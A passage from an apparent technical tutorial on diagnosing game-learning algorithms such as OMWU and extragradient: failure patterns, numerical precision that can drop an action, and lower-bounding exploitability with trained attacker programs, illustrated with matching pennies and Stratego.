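| Growing spiral | Swings, with rising peaks | Reaches or approaches zero | Grows about a quarter as fast per round, or disappears if the step was too long for EG or OGDA | Plain GDA or MWU, or too long a step |
| Closed orbit | Swings between fixed limits | Swings too | Nearly the same orbit, with twice as many rounds per lap | Alternating GDA |
| Flat stretch, then a jump | Stays small for a long time, then rises sharply | Falls by many orders of magnitude, then recovers | The flat stretch lasts about twice as long | OMWU in a game with a near tie |
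| Noise floor | Falls, then fluctuates around a level | Fluctuates | The floor drops if only the real step shrinks, and hardly moves if both steps of EG shrink | Noisy gradients |
| Penalty bias | Levels off smoothly above zero | Levels off | No change, but halving the penalty roughly halves the gap | A fixed penalty |
| Rounding | Levels off above zero, often at a high value | Exactly zero | Play settles at the same wrong profile | Too few digits |

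Under OMWU, the probability of an action that the equilibrium does not use should keep falling forever, so a falling smallest probability is not always a bad sign. The solution from step 4 shows which actions the equilibrium uses. In the near-tie game, the row player should use its second action about 1% of the time, so a probability of 10^-30 for that action is a warning.

### How many digits a run needs

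Cai and colleagues used 1,000 digits for OMWU in the near-tie game, but the precision a program needs depends on δ. For small δ, the KL divergence from equilibrium starts near log 2 and falls by only a few per cent in the first half lap. When the column player reaches its equilibrium strategy, the whole divergence comes from the row player. Solving for the probability of the row player's second action gives roughly

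2^(-1/δ).

For δ = 0.01 this is about 10^-30, as in the run described earlier. A computer's standard number formats can represent much smaller distances from 0 than from 1, so whether the program loses the action depends on what it stores. The table gives the approximate δ below which the program loses the action permanently, for small steps and equal starting probabilities.

| The program stores | Single precision | Double precision |
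|---|---|---|
| Only p, the probability of the first action | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Both probabilities separately | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| The total losses | No practical limit | No practical limit |

A program that stores totals should subtract the largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating. A computed probability may still round to zero, but it can become positive again when the totals change.

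A run that has lost the action looks as if it has converged. The row player keeps choosing its first action and the column player gradually moves to its own first action, after which a plot of the strategies would show two flat lines. But the gap at that profile is about 0.51.

The gap also has limited precision. With payoffs near 1,000, double precision gives errors of about 10^-13. If the gap falls along a straight line and then levels off near that level, the learning rule is probably fine. When the payoffs differ little from one another, subtracting a constant from all of them recovers some of the lost digits.

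### When nobody can compute the gap

In a game like Stratego, nobody can compute a best response. The usual substitute is to freeze the strategy and train a new program, the attacker, to beat it. The best possible opponent would win at least as much on average as the attacker does, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, which is half the duality gap.

Measured exploitability can be low because the strategies are strong or because the attackers are weak. Suppose the frozen profile in matching pennies is p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, which has a true exploitability of 0.3. One attacker plays column and learns to show heads 80% of the time, which wins 0.24 per round, while always showing heads would win 0.4. Another plays row, finds the best response and wins 0.2. The measured exploitability is half the attackers' combined winnings of 0.44, or 0.22. If both attackers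 had learned nothing and shown heads half the time, it would have been 0.

Lower bounds on exploitability also cannot reliably rank strategies. If attackers win 0.1 against one strategy and 0.2 against another, the first may still be more exploitable. Using the same attackers and training budget for both makes the comparison fairer, but one strategy may be harder to learn against without being less exploitable.

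This also affects guarantees for the best iterate. Liu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a regularized version of CFR and suggest keeping the best model seen in training. But finding that model requires measuring exploitability, which is hard in a large game. They also report that taking the last model worked well enough in their experiments.

Chance can even push an estimate above the true value. If someone trains 20 attackers that all win exactly 0 on average, tests each in 1,000 games with results of 1 or -1, and reports the best score, that score will typically be about 0.06. Choosing the attacker first and then measuring its winnings in new games avoids this. In the matching pennies example, 10,000 new games per seat would give a standard error of about 0.007, so the 95% lower limit would be about 0.208.

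A useful report would give:

- the result as "at least 0.208", with the confidence level and the number of test games;
- how the attackers learned, for how long, and whether they could see the frozen strategy's probabilities;
- the results of all attackers, including those that failed;
- a curve of winnings against training time, since winnings that are still rising mean the bound is probably loose;
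- the same attack on a smaller game with known exploitability, such as the five games Rudolph and colleagues used.

Finding 90% of the true exploitability in the smaller game is encouraging, but it does not justify dividing the large game's figure by 0.9. An upper bound needs a different approach, such as letting the attacker see the opponent's hidden pieces, which can only raise the most it could win. The exact best response in that easier game would give an upper bound, though often a very loose one, and a trained attacker would not be enough to establish it.
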